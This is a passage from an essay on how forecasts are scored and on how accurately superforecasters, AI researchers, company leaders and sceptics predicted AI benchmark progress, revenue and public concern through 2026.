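| 20% for each year, 2027 to 2031 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

If a forecaster names a single date, the score is the number of years they missed by. Spreading probability across dates worsens the score a little when the central date is right and improves it more when that date is badly wrong. The log score also works for dates, using the height of the probability curve at the actual date, but it doesn't reward near misses. If two forecasters each put 1% on 2028, and one put 90% on 2029 while the other put 90% on 2045, they get the same log penalty for an event in 2028.

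AGI forecasts pose a further difficulty because some people think AGI may never arrive. If a forecaster gives "never" a 1.7% chance and AGI does arrive, every later year adds a tiny amount to the CRPS, so the score grows without limit. The scorer therefore has to set an end date in advance.

When a forecast is of a quantity, how large the error seems depends on the unit used to measure it. Forecasters in the same tournament predicted how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. These forecasts were 32 and 60 times too high, though the errors look small in millions of tonnes. When a quantity grows by doubling, as METR's time horizon does, it makes more sense to measure the error in doublings. A forecast of 3.4 hours is then off by one doubling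 whether the answer is 1.7 hours or 6.8.

### Reading a calibration table

To check calibration, group a forecaster's probabilities and count how often the events in each group happened. This table covers 100 invented forecasts.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| 30% | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| 50% | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| 70% | 20 | 13 | 65% |
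| 90% | 20 | 15 | 75% |

In the last row, events that the forecaster called 90% likely happened three times in four, so this person is overconfident when nearly sure. The other rows are each off by a single event, which chance could easily explain.

The average Brier score for the table is 0.210. If the forecaster had stated the shares in the last column instead, the score would have been 0.2035, so perfect calibration would have improved it by less than 0.01. Most of the score comes from the forecaster's limited ability to tell which events would happen, or from luck nobody could have foreseen.

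A forecast can be well calibrated and still be useless. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, with a separate question on whether each will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one in a hundred succeeds, but the forecast doesn't help us tell who is more likely to win. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. This forecast is less well calibrated, because 20% of the favourites win rather than 10%. It still gets a better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099) and a better log score (0.032 against 0.056).

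In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005), Gneiting and Raftery say a forecast should be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated. A sharp forecast concentrates its probability on a few outcomes.

### Skill and easy questions

A Brier score of 0.0085 looks superb, but in the conclave the forecaster who knew nothing also scored below 0.01. To see how much a forecaster added, compare the score with that of a baseline forecast on the same questions:

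skill = 1 − (score / baseline score)

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, one who matches the baseline has 0, and one who does worse has a negative skill. The informed conclave forecaster has a skill of 0.14 relative to the 1% baseline. The forecaster in the calibration table has a skill of 0.16 relative to guessing 50%.

A forecaster's apparent skill depends heavily on the baseline. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) uses a forecast that ignores the content of every question, which is easy to beat. A market price is much harder to beat. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, examined ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasting that supplies the current price with its market questions. By August 2026, 442 forecasters had scored worse than that price, and none had clearly beaten it once Dominus allowed for the number of forecasters tested.

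Without a baseline, forecasters who answer easy questions look better than those who answer hard ones. If events of some kind happen with frequency b, someone who always states b expects a Brier score of b(1 − b). That is 0.25 for events that happen half the time and 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time. Suppose one person answers 5% to a hundred questions about unlikely disasters, five of which occur, while another answers a hundred evenly balanced questions and scores 0.18. The first person's Brier score of 0.0475 is much better, but it only matches the baseline for those questions, so their skill is zero. The second person improves on a baseline of 0.25 and has a skill of 0.28.

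Some subjects are also harder to forecast than others. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* estimates that good forecasters improve on a 50% guess by about 0.04 Brier points in sport and 0.13 on Metaculus, where most of the questions concern geopolitics. A score of 0.20 would therefore be excellent for football results and poor for Metaculus. Sports leagues try to keep matches even, which makes the results harder to predict.

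Forecasters who choose their own questions can exploit this. Sempere and Lawsen's *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that someone with an average Brier score of p(1 − p) should answer only questions whose probability is below p or above 1 − p. A forecaster with an average of 0.09 should therefore skip every question between 10% and 90%, even when they know the exact probability. The public may well need the most help with those questions.

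It is best to compare forecasters only on questions they all answered. When that is impossible, adjusting scores for question difficulty helps. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) subtracts the score of the median of the 11 preceding forecasts on the same question. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) subtracts the average score on each question and divides by the spread of those scores. Adjusted scores like these depend on who else took part, so a mediocre forecaster can score well if the others are weak.

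Adjusted scores can also be confusing. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, gives the superforecasters on ForecastBench a Brier score of 0.086, which is adjusted for difficulty and so isn't comparable with a raw score. The paper converts this into a "Brier Index" of 70.6% by taking the square root, subtracting it from 1 and multiplying by 100. The index is not the percentage of questions the superforecasters got right. Someone who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that doesn't is on the right side every time, but has an index of only 51%.

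Kučinskas and colleagues also claim that the index is strictly proper. A reader of their post doubted this, with good reason. On a single question, the index is just the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome, which rewards exaggeration. Gneiting and Raftery give a similar warning about skill scores, although for the Brier version the benefit of misreporting shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows. It is safer to calculate the index or a skill score once for a whole set of questions than to calculate it for each question and average the results.

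Questions that can resolve early in only one direction also distort a record. In 2026, a prediction that AI will pass some milestone by 2030 can be confirmed but not yet refuted. A list of the forecasts settled so far therefore makes people who expect fast progress look more accurate than they are. Paleka and colleagues would keep only questions on which either answer could have been verified by the time of grading. The olympiad question meets that condition if its deadline was the end of 2025, but a question with a 2030 deadline has to be left out until then.

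### People who give no probabilities

Many prominent forecasters never state a probability. Their predictions can still be counted as hits or misses if each has a deadline and a measure of whether it came true. Claims that something "could" happen belong in a separate column.

If a grader turns the tally into a Brier score, the result depends mostly on the probability the grader makes up for each "will". At 100%, someone with seven hits out of ten scores 0.30, worse than a person who answered 50% to everything, even if the seven were bold predictions that few others made. At 70%, the score is 0.21, but this credits the forecaster with perfect calibration that they never showed. It is better to compare the tally with how many of the same ten predictions a "no change" baseline would have got right.

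If a comparison with a probability forecaster is unavoidable, one can convert the probabilities into hits and misses by counting anything above 50% as a yes. This loses information, because the superforecasters' 2.3% and the experts' 8.6% both become one miss. It also gives forecasters no reason to be honest about how sure they are.

Sometimes one person's forecasts need both methods. Amodei's claim about 90% of code counts as a miss in the tally, but he gave his forecast of Nobel-level AI a probability of 70% to 80%. At the midpoint of 75%, that forecast's Brier score will be 0.06 if it comes true by March 2029, the end of his range, and 0.56 if it doesn't.

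## The record on AI capabilities, group by group

People who took part in organised surveys and tournaments mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Individuals who volunteered bold predictions with short deadlines mostly expected too much progress. Both groups have only a few dozen forecasts that have come due, and many of those concern the same few benchmarks.

### Superforecasters and specialists in 2022

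The largest test so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear weapons or pandemics. As Hadshar explains in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the participants worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts because they wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds.

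The tournament had 172 questions, some about the year 2100. The institute's report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* grades the 38 that resolved by mid-2025. Four of those were about what AI systems could do, and the table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (problems from mathematics contests) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
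| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams, up to professional level) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each percentage makes sense as the forecast chance of a score at least as high as the real one, or of gold at least as early, so an unbiased forecaster would average about 50%. The real outcomes fell in the top tenth of what the superforecasters had thought possible, and in the top quarter for the experts. The four mistakes were related, because better language models raised all three benchmark scores and also helped with the olympiad. Anyone who underestimated language models was therefore likely to get all four questions wrong.

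The experts did better on AI, but over all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate. According to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. This may be partly because specialists expected too much progress on the climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the specialists' median forecast was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The specialists also overestimated carbon capture by more than the superforecasters did. So the experts' advantage on AI may come less from special insight than from a habit of expecting rapid progress in their own field. That habit happened to be right for AI and wrong for hydrogen, but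 two fields are too few to tell whether it explains the advantage.

Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have placed them around the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual participants failed to beat two mechanical baselines, "no change" and "the trend continues". The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. That explanation doesn't apply to AI benchmarks, where "no change" would have been a terrible forecast.

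The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation. The medians were probably more accurate than a forecast of "no change", though the evidence is weak, and they were no more accurate than extrapolating the trend. The groups' forecasts for AI were still far too low because most members shared the same error, and a median only removes errors that differ from person to person.

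The organisers also hoped to learn whether accurate short-run forecasters held particular views about long-run dangers. They compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with the risks that person expected by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. Since the participants differed so little in skill and the questions were so few, the tournament could have missed a modest relationship. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

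### Benchmark scores one year ahead

The tournament's participants already had a warning about MATH. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. The forecasters used Hypermind, a prediction platform that pays people for accuracy. These were their forecasts for the first year.

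| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with deliberately misleading images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Progress was slower than they expected on the last benchmark, which tests how robust a vision system is.

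The 12.7% forecast for MATH was far too low only because Google announced its Minerva model's score of 50.3% on the day of the deadline. The previous best score was about 7%, so a day earlier the forecast would have been too high. The forecasters were still wrong to put almost no probability on such a jump, but we can learn little about them from one benchmark on one date.

Small prizes, about $20 per person per question, might explain some of the error, as might Hypermind's software, which limited how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a well-regarded forecasting group, around $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score without that limit. The 2022 result was already near the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

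Steinhardt had been even more pessimistic about MATH, so he published his own forecasts in July 2022, with his reasons. His *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) compares them with the results for June 2023. On MATH, the best score of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he was close on both. Metaculus did slightly better. The Hypermind forecasters missed badly on MMLU for the second year running.

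He also checked his reasoning, which few forecasters do. He had expected larger models and other improvements to raise MATH scores, and most of the causes he listed did contribute. But he had forgotten that developers would also train the larger models on more data, and had overlooked that a newer model might have less specialised mathematical training than Minerva. That reduced training held scores back.

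Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first, then the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and finally the Hypermind forecasters. He was judging his own forecasts, and on only two questions. The tournament had asked about 2024 rather than 2023, so he had to compare its forecasts with Metaculus's latest prediction instead of a result. The tournament's outcomes later supported his ranking of the experts above the superforecasters on these benchmarks. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters had given only a 5% chance that scores on MATH would pass 55% by 2024, apparently because many of them hadn't heard about Minerva. The experts were more likely to know about it, which may explain part of their advantage.

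A participant in both contests commented on Steinhardt's post that they had skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's result for months before OpenAI published it. Other insiders may have answered such questions anyway, and a crowd forecast that includes them will look more skilful than its ordinary members are.

Metaculus users have been less accurate on AI than on other subjects. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander cites a comparison of their forecasts on 1,373 yes-or-no questions with a simple formula that predicts events from how often they have happened before. The users beat the formula by 1.25 points overall, but by only 0.88 on the 56 questions about AI. AI may be harder to forecast, or Metaculus may have harder questions about it.

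### AI researchers

The researchers who build AI systems have the longest record. In 2016 Katja Grace, who later led the research group AI Impacts, asked 352 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. Alexander graded their median dates in early 2023. AI had reached six milestones earlier than they expected and six later or not yet, and only one result fell outside their 90% intervals. They correctly predicted that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023.

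Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, and the forecasts were far less accurate. Nine milestones came earlier than the new respondents expected and none came later. The respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so early. AI had already reached some of them before the survey began. For example, a poker program had beaten top professionals in 2019, but the median respondent didn't expect AI to play well enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027.

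ChatGPT, which OpenAI released three months after the survey, met five milestones that no system had met before. Respondents had expected these to take between four and ten years. This makes it less convincing to excuse their other errors by suggesting they assumed nobody would ask about something AI could already do. They also poorly predicted the order in which AI would master the tasks, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order.

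Alexander suspects that the success of the 2016 survey was largely luck. If people answer "about six years" to anything that sounds difficult but possible, they will say 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. The 2016 respondents would then look perceptive because AI happened to reach the medium-hard tasks about six years later. Between the two surveys, the typical milestone date became three years later, about halfway between no change and the six-year shift that this habit would produce.

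Their answers on human-level AI give another reason for suspicion. Grace asked some of them about tasks and others about jobs. The median date for machines that could do "every task" better and more cheaply than people was 2061. When respondents first considered several particular occupations and then estimated when all occupations would be automated, the median was 2138. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be about the same, but they differed by 77 years. The gap remained in the 2023 survey, although the date for every task had moved 13 years earlier in a single year, as Sarma and colleagues note. Few of the researchers can have held a firm view if the wording changed their answers this much.

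Researchers' worst forecasting errors are about mathematics. In 2016 they expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 2066, and in 2022 they expected it in 2037. In a December 2024 AI Impacts survey of more than 1,000 respondents, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054, according to Todd. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that an AI had solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians may need years to confirm that proof. In October OpenAI claimed to have solved hundreds of other open problems. If even a small share of these claims are correct, the median researcher was wrong by decades.

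### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

One-off surveys make it hard to see whether forecasters learn from such mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore puts new questions every month to the same panel of AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists, and also to superforecasters and members of the public. A panel's median forecast hides a lot of variation. Murphy and colleagues find that about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

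The panel's clearest miss so far concerns LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on its hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, the score expected for the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

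That jump looks larger than it was because the set had only 15 hard problems, so each was worth almost 7 percentage points. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had solved one problem each and three between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, including those three. The experts' forecasts were still clearly too low, but only by a few problems. Some panellists had expected much higher scores, including a quarter of the superforecasters, who forecast at least 60% by 2030.

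In the spring 2026 survey, the experts' median forecast for METR's 80% time horizon at the end of the year was 3.4 hours, close to the superforecasters' 3.5 and the public's 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This was already above the public's median and close to the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

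The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median answer was 2030 from experts, 2028 from superforecasters and 2037 from the public. The experts' two answers are hard to reconcile. Their forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026 matches the old pace of one doubling every seven months. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes only 1.2 more doublings, so reaching eight hours in the middle of 2030 would mean almost three years per doubling. Either the experts expected progress to slow sharply in January 2027, or many of them answered the second question without comparing it with the first. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months from the Mythos result, it would reach eight hours in early 2027.

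The superforecasters gave the earlier date this time, although in 2022 they had predicted slower progress than the experts on every AI question. Their views have also shifted more since then. Both groups rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale in the summer of 2025 and again nine months later, and the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 levels while the experts' rose by 0.20. It was fair to say in 2022 that superforecasters underestimated AI, but that may no longer be true.

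### Todd's comparison of eighteen months

In October 2026 Todd compared the groups' forecasts with each other and with his own. He is an interested party because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He joined the panel that August and made formal forecasts as a member. For his comparison, he took published forecasts for measures such as benchmark scores, time horizons and revenue, looked up the latest values, and noted which forecasts had predicted progress that was too slow or too fast. He didn't calculate Brier or log scores.

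| Measure | Other forecasts for the end of 2026 | Todd's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mostly below Todd's | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 14% (median expert) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | About 3 hours | 6 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders and *AI 2027* came closest and were only a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what the leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. Of his own five formal forecasts, he counts three as within his intervals so far and two as much too low.

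Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes, and other forecasters probably made the same mistakes. AI began improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether that would last. Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misread low benchmark scores. When progress is exponential, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a model that has just reached 4% may be about to gain much more than two points.

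The comparison has several weaknesses. The panellists gave medians for fixed dates, while the company leaders made remarks in interviews, and Todd had to decide what those remarks meant. Allowing a six-month forecast as many as 18 months to come true would improve almost any optimist's record. Progress was also unusually fast in this period, which favoured people who always expect fast progress. If progress had slowed to its earlier rate, the same method might have ranked the superforecasters first.

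Todd was also writing in October about forecasts for the end of December, so only forecasts that were too low could already have been shown to be wrong. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but that revenue had passed $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for frontier AI revenue may prove too high, but nobody will know until the year is over.

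His main finding probably holds despite these objections, since the misses on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were very large and came early. His ranking of the groups is less certain. Superforecasters were slightly above experts on the time horizon, and elsewhere the difference between the two groups is small compared with how far both were wrong. Not every median was too low. Respondents to AI Digest's survey for 2025 put FrontierMath at 40% by the end of that year, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the result as 40.7%.

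### Company leaders and other optimists

*2025 in AI predictions* seems to contradict Todd. Jessica Taylor, who wrote it, found that predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI. But she collected striking claims about the near future, and she suspects that people who make such claims tend to expect the most from AI. Todd's panellists, by contrast, had to answer whatever question they received. The table lists some of the claims Taylor collected, along with one of Sam Altman's from AI Forecast Ledger.

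| Forecaster | Prediction | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (2024) | AI "probably" smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI agents join the workforce | End of 2025 | Missed, according to the ledger |
| Aidan McLau (2024) | 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models solves a Millennium Prize Problem | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Julian Schrittwieser (2025) | AI can work alone for eight hours | Mid-2026 | True at 50% success, false at 80% |
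| Elon Musk (2025) | AI smarter than any human at anything, "next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Open |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft (2025) | AI can act over "infinitely long time horizons" | End of 2026 | Open |
| Sam Altman (2025) | AGI "probably" developed during the current presidential term | January 2029 | Open |

Musk's first prediction failed on any ordinary reading, because being "smarter than any single human" surely requires more than being better at some tasks. Taylor marks it only "mostly false" because AI already exceeded most people at some tasks, though it failed at others that are easy for a child. Musk then moved the date back by a year and became more certain. Todd's rule of thumb would give him until about 2027 to be right about the first claim, which is too generous to distinguish a forecaster who is a little early from one who is wrong.

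Altman's missed prediction is harder to judge. Companies did sell AI agents in 2025, and some customers used them for work. The ledger's short version of the prediction doesn't specify how many agents would have to join the workforce or how much they would have to do, so the verdict depends on how much the grader requires. The ledger counts only one of its five settled forecasts, the olympiad gold medal, as a success. But it covers only the most prominent public predictions, so this 20% success rate is not an estimate of how often AI leaders are right.

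Some of the optimists' misses were small. McLau's 60% earns a Brier score of 0.36 on a question that resolved "no", which is worse than a coin toss. But if the Navier–Stokes proof is correct, an AI solved a Millennium problem about nine months after his deadline. The median researcher in the December 2024 survey was wrong by about 28 years on a similar question, and Todd, who had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027, calls his estimate "woefully off". Amodei's claim about AI writing 90% of code clearly missed its date but was nearly true at his own company within a year. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was more accurate. He predicted in 2025 that world-class AI mathematicians would probably appear within a year, and Todd names him as one of the few people who foresaw what happened.

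Leaders therefore seem better at predicting what AI will learn to do than when it will. This may be because they can see which abilities are improving inside their companies but underestimate how long the last steps take. That doesn't explain Musk's claims that AI would be generally superior to humans, which seem more over-optimistic than Todd's "only a little" suggests. The leaders' record is strongest on mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer and companies can train models on the results.

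### Sceptics

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known critic of language models, has a mixed record too. He has bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on how many of a list of demanding tasks AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. For 2025 he predicted that no single system would solve more than four of them, and added that he wouldn't be shocked if none were reliably solved. Taylor marks this correct and thinks AI could perhaps do one of the tasks, on reading comprehension. Marcus deserves credit for giving a date and a number, but a "no change" baseline would have given the same forecast, and the bet is still open.

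Brundage was asked when AI would have capabilities dangerous enough to cause an incident with billions in damage or hundreds of deaths, and he answered that it unfortunately seemed to be 2025. Taylor judges this "likely false" because she found no strong sign of such capabilities. Brundage also expects AI that is clearly superhuman in most respects by the end of 2027, so readers will then be able to judge both men's forecasts on more than their bet.

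Marcus did worse on mathematics. He called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy", but by October 2026 it looked much closer to the truth than his dismissal. This assessment again depends largely on whether OpenAI's proofs hold up when checked.

Marcus's argument about reliability has held up better. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, from May 2026, he objected to the alarm over Mythos's time horizon of at least 16 hours, because that figure requires success only half the time. At an 80% success rate, Mythos's horizon was about three hours, and METR has published nothing for 95% or 99%. He also pointed out that METR tests only software tasks, and suggested testing whether a model can watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly. These points are correct, but they describe what METR's graph leaves out and don't predict how it will change. The 80% horizon had also roughly doubled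 that month.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI won't clearly beat trained people working in teams at geopolitical forecasting, and that prediction also stands for now. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, but parity isn't a clear lead. Good Judgment objects in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that most of the questions resolved so far have short deadlines and plenty of data, which suits AI, and that the benchmark leaves out teamwork and updated forecasts. Good Judgment has an obvious interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but ForecastBench hasn't tested AI against teams, as Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction requires.

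The broadest sceptical objection, which applies to nearly every score in this record, is that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, whereas work inside companies is messier. Ramez Naam argues this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would imply, and the gap was widening. These OpenAI figures cover only five months at one company, and Anthropic, whose staff report some of the largest gains, hasn't published comparable data. If the gap persists, the experts who expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks only in 2030 will have predicted much too slow a pace for METR's tests, but perhaps not for the work those tests are meant to represent.

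## The record on effects in society

Forecasts of AI's capabilities and forecasts of its effects on society usually come from different people, so comparing the two records partly means comparing the forecasters. The AI Digest survey for 2025 avoids this problem because the same people answered both kinds of question. They were mostly close on benchmark scores, but they greatly underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern.

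### The 2025 AI Digest survey

The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents, who could skip any question (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Most of them found it through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. In its analysis of the results, Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior, with 73% claiming some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction. A group with these views would probably be more likely than most to overestimate AI's effects in 2025.

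| Question, for the end of 2025 | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; an expert's solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
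| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky, because two opposite errors roughly cancelled out. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open and claimed a score of 24%. The median forecast was about 30 percentage points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards.

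Epoch AI read the reasons a few dozen respondents gave and found two likely causes of the miss on Cybench. Some respondents called the tasks hard but didn't extend the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. The survey may also have contributed by giving the best score so far as 35%. The organisers didn't know that a US government institute had already measured 45% for an OpenAI model.

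An outdated starting figure also explains part of the miss on revenue. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but by December OpenAI and Anthropic together were at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth. Applied to $6.4 billion, that gives about $22 billion, which removes roughly half of the error, measured as a ratio. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth. Many respondents extrapolated a doubling or tripling, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold. Respondents were also too confident about revenue. Only 58% of their 80% intervals contained the result, compared with 87% for SWE-bench Verified.

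The respondents who gave the highest forecasts of public concern expected job losses and worries about safety to draw attention to AI. Epoch AI suspects that many of the others simply chose a small round number.

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but they were no more accurate. Across the five benchmarks, the first group averaged −0.014 for accuracy and the second 0.059, on a scale where individuals ranged from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally skilled, chance would produce a gap at least this large 39% of the time. One year of benchmark scores may also be too little to distinguish the groups. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects AGI to take decades. According to Epoch AI, he differs from Eli Lifland largely over how well benchmarks measure progress towards AGI. The two could therefore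 make the same forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark despite expecting AGI at different times.

Three AI Futures Project staff members who shared their names came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They did especially well on Cybench and on public concern, which they expected to rise more slowly than the median respondent did. Lifland kept his entry anonymous because he was in charge of resolving the questions.

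AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced the second edition, which also includes questions about coding uplift. It closed on 25 January 2026 but has no final results yet because its questions cover the whole year.

### Why the benchmark questions were easier

Epoch AI suggests that respondents did worse on real-world effects partly because they had fewer good data series to extrapolate. Companies publish benchmark scores with every new model and compete to raise them, so even a crude trend line gives a reasonable forecast. Nobody publishes a comparable series for the harm done by AI-assisted crime or the number of jobs AI has replaced.

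Effects in society also depend on more people than benchmark scores or revenue do. One company can raise a benchmark score by itself. Revenue requires customers, but each can subscribe in a few minutes without asking anyone else. Employment falls only if managers reorganise work and the people they no longer need don't find other jobs.

Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. The remark fits the survey's results on public concern but not revenue, which grew faster than either group expected, so it would be wrong to delay every forecast about society by a few years.

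Benchmark forecasts may also have been unusually accurate in 2025. *Hurtling through 2026* made predictions in mid-January, and by early March its author already considered the one for METR's time horizon too conservative.

### Worried, but about other things first

Gallup polls Americans every month on what they think is the country's most important problem, and the AI Digest survey used this question to measure public concern. People answer in their own words and can name several problems. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows "Advancement of computers/technology" at 1% in September 2026, as in August and April, and below 1% in the other months since March. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership, and 13% named inflation.

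The measure is crude at such low levels. Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults in July, so 1% is about 12 people and the survey's median forecast of 2% would be 24. One month's poll can't reliably distinguish 0.6% from 1%. And someone who fears losing a job to AI may answer "unemployment", which Gallup counts separately.

Other questions show much more concern. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Bull (2026) reports an October poll in which 64% held that view. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. Before the midterm elections, however, voters still gave the most weight to the economy, healthcare and the Iran war (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). A forecaster who predicted "growing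 public concern about AI" without naming a poll could therefore claim success, but a prediction that AI would become a leading national issue was wrong.

Concern can also affect politics through local disputes. The State of AI Report predicted that opposition to data centres would sway some of the 2026 elections. In October it graded the prediction partly correct, because data centres had become a campaign issue and their critics had won primaries, but the general elections had not yet taken place.

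Polls about unemployment are a poor guide to AI's effect on jobs. Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026) shows that the share of Americans who call unemployment a very big problem rose from 25% in February 2025 to 36% in April 2026. Among Democrats it rose from 27% to 45%, but among Republicans only from 21% to 25%. If AI were the main reason for the rise, we would expect the increases to be closer in size, since Democrats and Republicans use the same technology and work in the same economy.

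### Radiologists after ten years

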